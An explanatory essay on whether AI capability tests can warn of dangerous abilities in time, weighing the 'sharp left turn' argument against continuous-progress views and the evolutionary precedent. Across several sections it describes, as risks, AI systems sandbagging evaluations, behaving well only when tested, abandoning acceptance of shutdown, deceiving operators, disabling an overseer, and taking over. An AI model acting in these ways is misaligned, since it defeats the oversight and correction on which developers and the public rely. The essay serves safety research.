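# Sudden Capability Generalization and the Limits of Testing as a Warning of AI Risk

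## What a warning from tests depends on

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The tests help a developer decide whether a finished model is safe to release. They are also meant to give early warning, so that if a model comes partway to a dangerous level, its developer can prepare before a later model reaches it. That works only if ability grows slowly enough, or in small enough steps, for a test to detect it before it reaches that level.

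Some safety researchers doubt that tests will give warning of AI risk. In the scenario they call the "sharp left turn", an AI system's abilities spread quickly to many fields that its training did not cover, while its alignment, meaning how far it pursues what its developers intend, does not keep up. Debate about this scenario tends to conflate three questions: whether ability jumps at all, whether tests would miss a jump, and whether a system that behaved well before a jump would still do so afterward. These questions can reasonably have different answers, and tests can also fail to give warning when there is no jump.

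### How developers make and test a model

A modern general-purpose model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers ("weights") that turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Its abilities come from training, and nobody writes them in by hand. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In pretraining, developers feed the model enormous amounts of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, for instance in predicting the next word. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model a broad base of knowledge. Developers then refine the model, in large part through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries things and the training process rewards good results. The reward may depend on people's preferences between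 answers, or on an automatic check of a mathematical solution or code. In self-play, a form of RL best known from games, a system improves by playing against copies of itself.

Developers can forecast part of the outcome of training with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier training runs that relate performance to model size, data or compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training). Outcomes that matter for safety are often harder to forecast because they depend on generalization, which is how well the model does on tasks or in settings that training did not cover. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that developers don't learn what a new model can do until they test it, and sometimes not even then.

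A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes such evaluations as structured tests in a given domain. Arguments about the pace of progress often cite a measure called the time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the independent evaluator METR, gives for many leading models. METR has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. The AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve for the probability of success against task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR also reports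 an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

A two-hour horizon describes task difficulty, not how long the model works. On tasks it completes, a model is typically several times faster than a person. The horizon also does not mean that the model has an even chance of completing each two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

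Success on a task proves that a model can do it, but failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the result also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and computing budget that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a cybersecurity test in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the software flaws of one common type. With better supporting software from other researchers, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it had several. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports METR's finding that, on some tasks where a model acts on its own over many steps, elicitation makes a much bigger difference than a change of model version.

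Behavioural evaluations instead test what a model tends to do, such as whether it stays within its instructions. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) divides its proposed tests into those for dangerous capabilities and those for a propensity to use capabilities harmfully. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) likewise separates the tasks a model can complete from the behaviours it may exhibit in completing them. Anthropic's automated alignment assessment is a behavioural evaluation that tests for things like deception and cooperation with misuse. In *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, the company reported low levels of both for Mythos 5, similar to those of its earlier model Opus 4.8.

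An early warning is hard to build from behavioural results alone. To measure capability, a tester can rank tasks by difficulty and track how models progress through them. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that the field has lacked a comparably simple formal model for tendencies, and that most indicators have just averaged how often a bias appears. The paper proposes its own model, with trial benchmarks for traits such as risk aversion. But nobody can yet say that a model is "three doublings away" from deceiving its users, so warnings of this kind apply only to capability.

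### Lead time

The alarm level is a test result, set below the dangerous level, at which precautions are supposed to start. The warning margin is the difference in capability between the two levels. Developers use their own terms, such as "alert thresholds" and "safety buffer" in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Lead time is the calendar time between the alarm and the arrival of the dangerous capability. Forecasters of natural hazards use the term similarly. In *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025), it is the time left before a hazard begins, and the warning level can rise as that time shrinks even if the hazard has become no more severe or certain.

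A flood forecaster can estimate the time to onset directly. An AI developer has to convert a distance in capability into months, and for that it needs a rate of progress. With time horizons, the usual rate is the doubling time, the time the horizon takes to double:

lead time = (margin in doublings × doubling time) − delay before the next test and its report

Suppose a developer sets its alarm at a 4-hour time horizon and assumes that danger begins at 32 hours. From 4 to 8, to 16, to 32 is three doublings. If each takes four months, close to the 131 days that METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives for models since 2023, the developer has twelve months before any deduction for delay. (The two levels are invented for the illustration. Leading models have left the lower one behind: *I underestimated AI capabilities again* cites an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.)

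Progress could depart from its trend just after the model passes the alarm level, through either a level shift or a slope change. A level shift is a one-time rise above the trend, after which progress may continue at the old rate. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate. The last column below adds a delay of three and a half months, the longest a developer would face if it tests every three months and needs two weeks to run and review each test.

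| What happens after the alarm level | Doublings left × months each | Lead time with no delay | Lead time with a 3.5-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trend holds | 3 × 4 | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Level shift worth two doublings | 1 × 4 | 4 months | 0.5 months |
| Level shift worth three doublings | 0 × 4 | none | none |
| Doubling time halves | 3 × 2 | 6 months | 2.5 months |

A level shift reduces the margin by a fixed amount, so a developer that knew the size of the largest plausible shift could lower the alarm to allow for it. Moving the alarm from 4 hours to 2 adds one doubling to the margin, or four months of warning. After a slope change, the same move adds only two months, because each doubling takes half as long. The estimate of the dangerous level matters just as much as the trend. If danger begins at 16 hours and not at 32, the developer has four months less warning than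 it expected at the original pace.

When the margin is narrow, the delay in getting test results can decide whether a warning comes in time. METR needs about a thousand runs to measure one model. In theory these take a day, but in practice the process takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need fixing, and people have to check whether the model cheated. Outsiders may wait much longer, since METR publishes results only for public models and sometimes skips a release. Waiting for a visible gain before scheduling tests is also risky. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects to this practice because a jump may already be too large to prepare for by the time anyone notices it.

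The relation also applies to measures other than time horizons. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for example, is a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks to compare models of different generations. On a scale like that, one divides the margin in points by the points gained per month.

### Five ways a warning can fail

A warning can fail in five ways: a level shift, a slope change, an untested ability, a saturated test, and behaviour that differs after the gain.

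A level shift can happen without a bigger training run. A system may have a capability overhang, meaning abilities it already has in part but can't fully show because it lacks one skill or people use it poorly. Fixing that problem can raise performance all at once, as happened when GPT-4 Turbo got better supporting software. The alarm may then be of little use. Developers usually set it to go off at a precursor, a lesser ability they expect to see before the dangerous one, but Barnett and Thiergart note that the two could arrive together if both depend on the same underlying improvement.

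A slope change is hard to recognise in time. If the doubling time in the example falls from four months to two just as the model reaches 4 hours, the horizon two months later is 8 hours, compared with about 5.7 hours on the old trend. By then a third of the six months has passed, and only later results can show whether the jump reflects a lasting acceleration or one unusually good model.

If nobody tests for an ability, it has no alarm level, so testers can't calculate a lead time. Testers begin by imagining how a model could cause harm, and they can overlook a possibility. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might find biological threats that people miss. Testers can also choose a precursor that turns out to be unnecessary. If a model can develop the dangerous ability without the precursor, it may fail the precursor test right up until it has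 that ability.

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates them. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) described even its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, and in May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In the worked example, a developer relying on those tasks would get its alarm at 4 hours as planned but would have no reliable measurements past 16 hours, one doubling short of the dangerous level. This is a good reason to have tests both at the dangerous level and within a margin of it, as *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises. Tests tied directly to a danger threshold can saturate too. A version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored in the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation, on an evaluation that Anthropic said appeared saturated. Such a score cannot show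 how far past the threshold a model might be.

The last failure concerns how a model uses its abilities. A developer may assume that good behavioural results from weaker models carry over to a stronger one. One reason they might not is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is probably being tested. Such a model could behave well in tests and differently elsewhere. It could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues report that this has already happened in experiments. Sandbagging would also distort the capability results, so the tests might never give a warning.

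Only one of the five, the level shift, requires a discontinuity. A curve can stay continuous when its slope changes, and an untested or unmeasurable ability can grow as smoothly as any other. Behaviour may change when a gradually improving model becomes good enough to tell a test from real use. So even proof that AI progress is smooth would remove only part of the worry, though it would be highly relevant to the sharp left turn, which requires ability to rise fast in many fields at once.

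Whether progress looks smooth or sudden also depends on the unit it is measured against. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's assumption that general capabilities rise without large jumps relative to compute, data and research effort. The paper makes no such assumption about calendar time, because AI systems that do research could increase the effort so quickly that gradual progress per unit of effort becomes sudden in calendar time. Progress can also be sudden relative to training compute, as when GPT-4 Turbo went from 5% to 71% without being retrained. When progress is measured by release, the size of each gain depends on how often a company releases models. If capabilities double every four months, a company that releases a model every eight months shows a fourfold gain each time, while one that releases every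 two months shows a gain of about 40%. (Claude Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5 by only two and a half months.) A gain can also appear sudden between tests because the tester skipped a model, or because the test had no tasks of medium difficulty on which partial progress would show. Precautions take calendar time to put in place, so developers need to know how much calendar time a warning gives them, but much of the evidence about jumps is in other units and has to be converted.

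## The argument for a sudden, general gain in competence

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment non-profit, described the "sharp left turn" in a 2022 essay, *A central AI alignment problem*. He predicts that some team will eventually build an AI that performs very well far outside its training. It would master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less on its own. It would probably need no training in its most skilled feats, much as people reached the Moon without natural selection for rocket engineering. As its abilities spread, its alignment would turn out to be shallow.

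### Soares's reasoning

Soares starts from the idea that good reasoning has a common structure. Many different training tasks teach a system the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and a simple logic underlies those lessons, just as arithmetic underlies many facts about sharing apples. He calls this structure an "attractor well". Training on enough varied tasks tends to push a system into the well from wherever it starts, and the system can then handle tasks it wasn't trained on, even if it hasn't gone far into the well. He thinks humans are nowhere near the bottom, yet they outdo chimpanzees at an enormous range of things.

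The attractor well shapes how a system reasons but does not determine its objective. Soares calls the objective a free parameter because a good reasoner can pursue almost any, so better reasoning does not correct a wrong one. He sees no comparably strong well drawing an AI's objectives toward those of its developers.

Soares also expects the gain in ability to damage whatever alignment the system had before. Suppose training has taught a weak system to let its operators switch it off. Once the system reasons well, it will notice that being switched off would prevent it from achieving almost any objective, which gives it a reason to abandon the habit. Soares compares such habits to mistakes in arithmetic, which disappear once someone learns to do arithmetic properly.

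The example of a fictional developer called OpenMind shows how this might look from inside a company. OpenMind trains its systems in video games and simulations, and finds that simple methods make them pursue objectives that its staff describe in English. It trains them to let certain characters remove them from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown, and to refrain from strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft, as practice for limiting side effects. The systems answer moral questions as well as they answer any others. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system takes the sharp left turn. OpenMind had trained it not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and that lesson carries over to new fields. Its acceptance of shutdown does not, and it begins to deceive its operators where deception is useful. Before the turn, the system would have done well on tests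 of both lessons. If Soares is right, the difference is that an accurate view of bad situations helps with any objective, while accepting shutdown helps only the developer.

The argument does not depend on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself and uses the gain to redesign itself again. Soares writes in a footnote that self-improvement is one way such a gain could happen, but that he mainly means intelligence general enough to be dangerous, which humans have without being able to rewrite their own brains.

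In another footnote he answers the complaint that nobody could prove him wrong. He doesn't count good answers to moral questions as evidence either way, because he expects AI systems to keep improving on measures of alignment until the sharp left turn. He admits that people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late, since most of the advance evidence he expects has already come in. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI pass certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn, but he doesn't name these thresholds and only hopes to recognise them when they come. That makes the prediction about capability very hard to score, and it gives good behavioural results almost no weight. This is a weakness in the theory, but it doesn't show the theory to be false, because if a danger exists only above some level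 of ability, tests below that level will look the same whether the danger is real or not.

### Yudkowsky's list and the 2025 book

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long numbered list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone, attributes the same asymmetry to the feedback a system gets. When a system has a false belief, its predictions fail and training corrects it. Training doesn't correct an objective that agrees with the developer's on every training case and differs elsewhere, because the objective causes no errors during training. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks that training a capable system to accept human correction is like training one that understands arithmetic to hold that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception may last on problems close to the training set, but it will probably break on unfamiliar ones, because everything else the system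 has learned contradicts it.

Several of Yudkowsky's items concern testing. Developers can train and test a system only where they would survive a failure, so its alignment has to carry over from safe conditions to dangerous ones. Some problems may not arise in safe conditions at all, since a system can't weigh a real opportunity to overpower its operators until it has one. A staged opportunity is a different situation, and he expects training against bad behaviour there to produce patches that later fail. He also considers when a system might start to look more aligned than it is. With no data on the order in which alignment problems appear, one could guess that this one falls in the middle, so about half would come after it, when outward behaviour is no longer a reliable guide. A sharp gain in capability could set off many of these problems at about the same time, and developers would then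 lose the chance to fix them one by one.

*Sharp Left Turn*, a later commentary on Soares's essay, describes how ordinary training might cause this. Early in reinforcement learning, a network may be a loose collection of rules of thumb that together roughly pursue some goals. A more unified, goal-directed version would score higher, so training pushes the weights toward it. But the unified version stores its goal differently, and training favours it for its performance, whether or not its goal matches the goals the rules pursued. *Sharp Left Turn* presents this as an intuition, without experiments, and says the change could be gradual or abrupt.

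In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Part of the book follows a fictional AI named Sable. According to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a set of notes to a retelling of the story, Sable's developer uses new techniques that make the AI perform better the more machines it runs on in parallel. Nobody knows what Sable will be able to do until training ends, so in this story results from models trained by older methods are a poor guide to its abilities.

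The book's main argument is that training will leave an AI with a complicated mixture of strange drives that happened to produce rewarded behaviour. At least one of these drives is likely to be open-ended, meaning the AI could always satisfy it slightly better by using more matter and energy. The book concludes that a superintelligence with such drives would take over and leave nothing that people value.

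The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a critique of the book shortly before joining Anthropic, shares the worry about strange drives but doubts that they have to be fatal. Image classifiers, for example, make mistakes no person would make, yet many are reliable enough to use. He also points out that models learn from human text, so they acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, which makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives. More importantly, he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares set the standard too high. An AI's values would need to be exactly right if people planned to let it optimise the whole future without supervision, but to follow instructions safely, it only has to reject options such as resisting shutdown or seizing power when it actually has them.

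Carlsmith also disputes the inference that an AI with one open-ended drive would attempt a takeover. It might be strongly averse to the actions involved, afraid of failing, or content with what it can get legitimately. The book assumes that takeover has almost no downside for the AI, which may be true of an AI with overwhelming power but is less plausible for the intermediate systems that developers will have first. Carlsmith concedes that an AI's refusal to go rogue still has to hold in new situations, the first time it matters, and that strange drives make this harder to predict. An AI determined to reach a goal may also find a harmful method that its scruples don't cover. His critique therefore lowers the standard that alignment has to meet after a gain in ability, but leaves open whether alignment will meet it. He doesn't try to settle whether ability will jump.

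### The claims inside the argument

Soares's essay runs several predictions together. A group of alignment researchers who wanted to make the argument more concrete separated them like this:

- **Claim 1:** an AI's abilities will generalize far, to many fields that nobody optimised it for.
- **Claim 1a (optional):** they will do so in all these fields at the same time.
- **Claim 1b (optional):** they will do so in a discrete transition and not continuously.
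- **Claim 2:** alignment methods that worked before will fail during the transition.
- **Claim 3:** people will be unable to prevent the transition or to align the system through it, because they don't notice in time or because they notice and can't find a solution.

The optional claims raise the risk, but the danger doesn't depend on them. One of the researchers later noted that their more general account of how AI could cause a catastrophe uses claims 1 and 3, and probably a weaker form of claim 2, but not 1a or 1b.

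For claim 1, the main mechanism they propose is learning outside the training process. A model that writes documents for its own later use, searches for better prompts or gives work to other AI systems could improve faster than training improves it, much as human culture changes faster than human genes. In a follow-up essay, also from 2022, Soares argues that this would defeat the common plan of catching bad behaviour and training it away. The plan depends on each training step making the system a little more capable and also a little better aligned. If most of the gain comes from the system's own notes and discoveries, it happens without training steps that could adjust the system's objective. Whether he is right depends a good deal on where future gains come from.

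Paul Christiano and Gabriel Alfour discussed a version of this problem in December 2022. Alfour, of the AI safety company Conjecture, worried that a model able to take notes on the internet would keep part of its knowledge there, where tools that examine its weights couldn't find it. Capability evaluations would also miss that knowledge if they tested a fresh copy without the notes, and so would understate what the working system can do.

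Training might also give a model a general learning method in place of a collection of separate tricks. The model can then pick up a new field quickly from whatever material it has, whereas a model with one trick per field improves only where training adds or sharpens a trick.

Another possibility is that the model suddenly becomes able to sustain much longer chains of reasoning. This could happen if developers give it a memory and its knowledge builds up to some critical point. Developers might also try to withhold memory and fail, because the model's outputs affect the world and traces of them return in its later inputs. Or an explanation of how to reason step by step in some field might let the model do a week's worth of thinking with the computation it used to need for a day's worth. An alignment method that developers had checked only on shorter reasoning might then stop working.

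All of these could happen gradually. The researchers explain a sudden jump by capability overhang, in which one weak ability holds back many others until it improves. That ability might be situational awareness, meaning the system's knowledge of what it is and how it is trained and deployed, which it could use in its plans. It might also be learning from low-quality data. The researchers compare the effect to few-shot prompting, in which a few worked examples in a prompt bring out an ability the model already had. The weights don't change at that moment, so alignment methods that work by changing them can't correct for the change in behavior.

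### A worked case of overhang

Suppose that a task in any of five fields requires both a skill specific to that field and a skill that all five share, such as noticing one's own mistakes. A model applies the field-specific skill correctly 90% of the time and the shared skill correctly 10% of the time. If the two are independent, it succeeds at 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of tasks. If the shared skill then improves to 90%, the success rate rises to 81% in all five fields at once, although the model has learned nothing new about any of them.

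A tester who scores only whole tasks sees 9% in each field and may conclude that the model knows little about any of them. But a field skill of 0.1 and a shared skill of 0.9 would give the same score, so the tester can't tell an ignorant model from a knowledgeable one with a single weakness. At the next release, this tester sees all five scores rise to 81%, which looks like five breakthroughs. A tester of the shared skill sees one change, from 10% to 90%. If this second tester has also measured the field skills, perhaps by giving the model help with the shared part, the overhang is visible in advance, because each field skill is already at 90% and only the shared skill is low.

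Knowing about the overhang doesn't slow the gain in the shared skill, though. If the skill goes from 0.1 to 0.9 between two rounds of tests, both testers find out on the same day. The tester of the shared skill gets an earlier warning if the skill improves step by step and tasks use it repeatedly. In the table below, the skill rises by 0.2 with each release. The last column is for tasks that need the skill to work five times in a row, so the chance of success is 0.9 times the skill's score raised to the fifth power.

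| Release | Shared skill | Success if a task needs it once | Success if a task needs it five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 9% | below 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 27% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 45% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.7 | 63% | 15% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 81% | 53% |

On the five-step tasks, the first three releases score close to zero, the fourth scores 15%, and the fifth scores 53%. Testers who measure the shared skill directly see a 20-point gain with each release and could extrapolate the trend by the third. This works only if they know which skill limits the model's performance. If they measure the wrong one, they get no more warning than they would for an ability that nobody tests.

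Capability tests can therefore fail to warn even if only some of the claims are true. Claim 1 is enough if abilities spread to a field that nobody tests. In fields that developers test, the failure requires either claim 1b or continuous growth fast enough to cross the warning margin between two tests. Claim 1a makes the problem worse because a rise in one field no longer gives testers early notice about the others. Claim 2 does not affect capability tests unless the newly misaligned system underperforms on purpose.

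Claim 2 is the one that matters for behavioural tests, and it can come true whether the change is fast or slow. Claims 1a and 1b would just leave less time to notice. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the wider debate, traces part of the disagreement about claim 2 to different assumptions about autonomy, since some people picture an AI that works largely on its own and others picture one under close supervision. Under claim 3, the tests failed if people never saw the change coming, but if people saw it and couldn't fix the alignment in time, the tests worked and gave too little lead time.

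### The case for continuous progress

The best-known case against claim 1b comes from Christiano, an alignment researcher who was at the Alignment Research Center when he spoke with Alfour. In *Takeoff speeds*, a 2018 essay that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated online, he predicts that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, far above anything in modern times, so people would see AI transform the economy before the most extreme changes arrived.

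He reasons that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that would already have enormous effects. Developers try to make their systems useful, so if general competence is very useful, they will give up speed or pay more to get it as early as possible. It should therefore first appear in a weak and expensive form. Investors have a similar incentive. If some sum could buy an AI able to take over the world, then half that sum, spent six months earlier, could probably have bought one able to transform the world and earn six months of huge profits.

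Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a response to *AGI Ruin*, applies this view to alignment. Yudkowsky assumes that alignment must survive a drastic shift from low to high intelligence. Christiano sees no such shift in any foreseeable way of building AI, because developers can keep training a system while its intelligence gradually increases. He also doubts that an AI would hide its abilities for long, since training favours systems that do impressive things. By the time an AI can do something alarming, an earlier one should already have done something slightly less impressive. He accepts that alignment has to be right on the first critical try, but he thinks researchers can learn a great deal beforehand. For example, they can study deception in weaker systems, and if they solve it, they can also study the problems it would have hidden.

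If Christiano is right, a weaker version of a dangerous ability will come before the full version, but possibly not long before. He thinks AI could go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition within years, with a real chance that it takes only months. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* explains that progress can be this fast without being discontinuous, because a single mode of growth can keep accelerating, whereas a discontinuity requires a switch to a new mode, seen as a jump in capability or in its rate of change. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* notes that even Christiano's continuous scenario is much faster than any mainstream view, and therefore expects that settling the dispute would change little in AI safety work. That is too strong for testing, because a developer that expects an earlier, weaker version of each danger has good reason to look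 for it. Christiano isn't certain that progress will be continuous, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gives a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three.

Yudkowsky replies that a slightly worse AI may well come first and have nothing like the same effects. He compares this to nuclear chain reactions in two reactors of almost identical design. If every 1,000 neutrons in one reactor produce 999 in the next generation, the reaction dies out, and after 10,000 generations about one neutron is left for every 22,000 at the start. If every 1,000 in the other produce 1,001, there are by then about 22,000 neutrons for every one at the start. In his view, AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, likewise added little to existing AI technology but still broke the trend in Go performance. Such cases prove that small changes can have abrupt results, but not that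 AI development will resemble a chain reaction more than it resembles the many technologies that improve by small steps. Yudkowsky accuses Christiano of assuming smooth progress as the default without arguing for it, but his own choice of comparisons also needs an argument.

A comment under *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests that a long period of predictable progress could end in a jump in capability if developers worked out how to generate much better general training data, as RL and self-play do in narrower settings.

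Yudkowsky and Christiano are closer on sudden changes in behaviour than on sudden changes in ability. Yudkowsky points out that an AI able to conceal 95% of what it is doing has reason to wait, while one able to conceal everything has reason to act, so a small gain in skill can reverse what it does. Christiano described a similar case to Alfour, in which an AI behaves well because an overseer corrects it whenever it cheats. Once it is clever enough to disable the overseer, it does so, with no failed attempts along the way. Its ability grows continuously, but behavioural tests give no warning unless someone has built the right experiment. Christiano thinks researchers could reproduce this in the laboratory beforehand and that leading developers would take the result seriously, while Alfour doubted that bad behaviour in a laboratory would persuade anyone. A commenter under *A non-review of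 If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues more generally that at some stage failures become fatal, so developers can no longer learn from them, and that alignment has to carry over into that stage even if progress is continuous.

Yudkowsky's main example is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' brain technology but less than 10% of their impact on the environment. Christiano answers that natural selection didn't favour that kind of impact, whereas AI developers are working directly toward usefulness, so a sudden rise in humans' impact is weak evidence that AI's impact will also rise suddenly.

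## What human evolution can show

Yudkowsky's comparison of humans with chimpanzees and Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* both rely on the only natural case of general intelligence appearing. Natural selection worked on apes without foresight and produced a species that broke the trends of the whole animal kingdom. With machines, people travel faster, climb higher and carry heavier loads than any other animal, although selection never favoured those feats. Soares infers that AI training could produce a similar break.

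The example also contains a claim about goals. Selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and it gave them hunger and sexual desire, which at the time led them to do so. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms to avoid it. Soares expects an AI's alignment to fail in much the same way. This claim and the one about sudden gains in ability need separate evidence, because a species could gain its abilities slowly and still lose interest in having descendants.

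The trends Soares picks jumped at very different times. Humans had roughly their present anatomy and intelligence 100,000 years ago. In a survey of technology trends for the research group AI Impacts, Grace (2020) dates a jump in ship size to the SS Great Eastern in 1858 and one in altitude to the Paris Gun in 1918. A general ability to learn and invent came first, and the feats followed one at a time. The human case therefore supports the claim that abilities can spread far beyond what selection favoured, but it supports the claim that they arrive in every field at once only on an evolutionary timescale.

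### Pope's explanation

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the alignment researcher Quintin Pope argues that the human jump in capability had a specific cause that AI development lacks. In his account, almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and its genes carry only a slight change in the balance of traits to the next generation. Humans got around this through culture. Adults teach children, who start from a better position and have more to teach in their turn.

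Pope estimates how much learning was going to waste. He assumes, conservatively, that a brain makes two learning updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 updates per second × about 630 million seconds ≈ 1.2 billion updates per generation

Natural selection takes one step per generation. If culture keeps only a ten-thousandth of what people learn in that time, it still advances about 100,000 times as fast as selection. The inputs are guesses, and the estimate treats one brain update as worth one step of selection (Pope suspects it is worth more). But even if culture kept only a millionth, it would still be over 1,000 times as fast. The ratio of brain updates to selection steps can't explain why humans advanced this way and chimpanzees didn't, since a chimpanzee's brain also makes an enormous number of updates per generation. That difference depends entirely on the fraction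 of learning that culture keeps.

Pope describes a capability overhang, in which brains could already learn quickly but poor transmission held back the results. He accepts that there was a jump, but he thinks individual brains improved smoothly and that AI has no comparable overhang. Developers put most of their computing budget into one large run and keep what it learns, rather than training millions of small models, deleting them all, and then slightly changing the design. Pope doubts that OpenAI used as much compute to tune GPT-4's design as it did for the final run. He also cites a research method in which an outer training loop improves an inner one. The inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much compute as the outer, far less than a billion times, and later researchers got about the same performance with almost none of the inner loop.

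Developers also discard earlier learning when they train each new model from scratch, but saving it would gain little because training compute grows so fast. If each model uses ten times the compute of the one before, all its predecessors together used about 11% as much (a tenth, plus a hundredth, plus a thousandth, and so on). Recovering all that learning would fall far short of a 100,000-fold acceleration.

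Pope compares evolution to a car maker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. He says other car makers have nothing to learn from it, and he wants forecasters to stop citing evolution altogether, even as an illustration. He still thinks AI could advance very quickly if AI systems do AI research or seek out their own training data. He expects either to produce a smaller relative jump than culture gave humans, and he expects developers to be able to study it in advance.

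He rejects the claim about goals too. A modern person's brain learns from birth in the modern world, so ancient and modern humans are like two training runs of one design on different data, rather than a single trained system that behaved well until it met new inputs. This is a good objection to treating condoms as a failure of generalization, but it is less reassuring about AI. Developers also keep training new systems on new data, and the human case would then suggest that the resulting goals depend heavily on the details.

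### Whether culture explains the jump

Pope's critics dispute that other animals lose nearly everything they learn. One commenter under *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* points out that many species learn from their parents' behaviour, and argues that if passing on knowledge were what set humans apart, all of those species should have built civilizations. Another commenter offers a better version of Pope's argument, in which what matters is whether each generation passes on more than the last. Lion cubs learn to hunt by watching, but a lioness has no more to teach than her mother had, whereas human culture keeps adding to what each generation inherits.

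The evidence from animals mostly favours this version. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, a review, describes a three-stage puzzle in which chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys failed to build on steps they had learned, even though the later stages held better food. But the line between humans and other animals isn't sharp. Two studies of birds met all of the review's core criteria for cumulative culture. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* discusses field evidence that techniques such as nut-cracking and honey extraction built up over time, although researchers have to infer that history. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* found the ability described in its title, which scientists had credited only to humans.

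Human culture also seems to have developed in stages. In *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, Colagè and d'Errico (2025) judged the simplest kind of teaching that could have sustained each of 103 cultural traits from the last 3.3 million years, such as stone hammers, fishing traps and burials. They changed about 12% of their scores after consulting specialists. In their reconstruction, people could explain things to each other by 600,000 years ago, perhaps with gestures and words, and a tipping point for modern language came between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago. These dates rest on judgements about what a skill requires, but other work also points to a long process. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places the earliest evidence of cumulative culture between about 750,000 and 125,000 years ago. In *A continuous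 record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) find no gap in the early African record long enough to suggest that toolmakers lost their craft.

At Pope's 20 years per generation, the tipping point alone lasted 5,000 generations. That is quick compared with 3.3 million years, but it leaves time for genes to change along with culture, so the record can't show that culture alone caused the jump. The first commenter lists other possible causes, including competition to outwit other people that drove up brain size, the demands of living in larger groups, and selection against aggression. A comment on Pope's essay adds that farming brought a second jump long after people had culture, and that learning no longer being lost between generations doesn't obviously explain it.

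The cause of the jump in human capabilities matters for AI. If humans jumped because they could pass on more information, developers can look for places where AI systems lose what they learn. But humans may instead have hit on a particular trick, such as symbolic language. One critic of Pope compares this to plugging a modem into an old telephone line, where the gain comes all at once because the line could always carry far more than voice calls used. Developers would not find an overhang like that by measuring how much learning is lost.

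### What one precedent can establish

The human jump would still have some value as a precedent even if it were correctly explained. Another of Pope's critics imagines a history in which humans gained their abilities steadily over millions of years and consciously tried to have as many descendants as possible. Learning of such a history would surely have made anyone who expected a sharp left turn in AI less confident. The actual history should therefore make them at least slightly more confident.

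In effect, Pope claims that a sudden jump in human capabilities was equally likely whether or not AI will make one. If the human jump was instead 1.5 times as likely in the case where AI will jump, someone who began with a 30% probability of an AI jump should move to about 39%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the effect can be modest. To the extent that Pope's explanation is right, it brings the ratio of the two likelihoods closer to 1, though not necessarily all the way.

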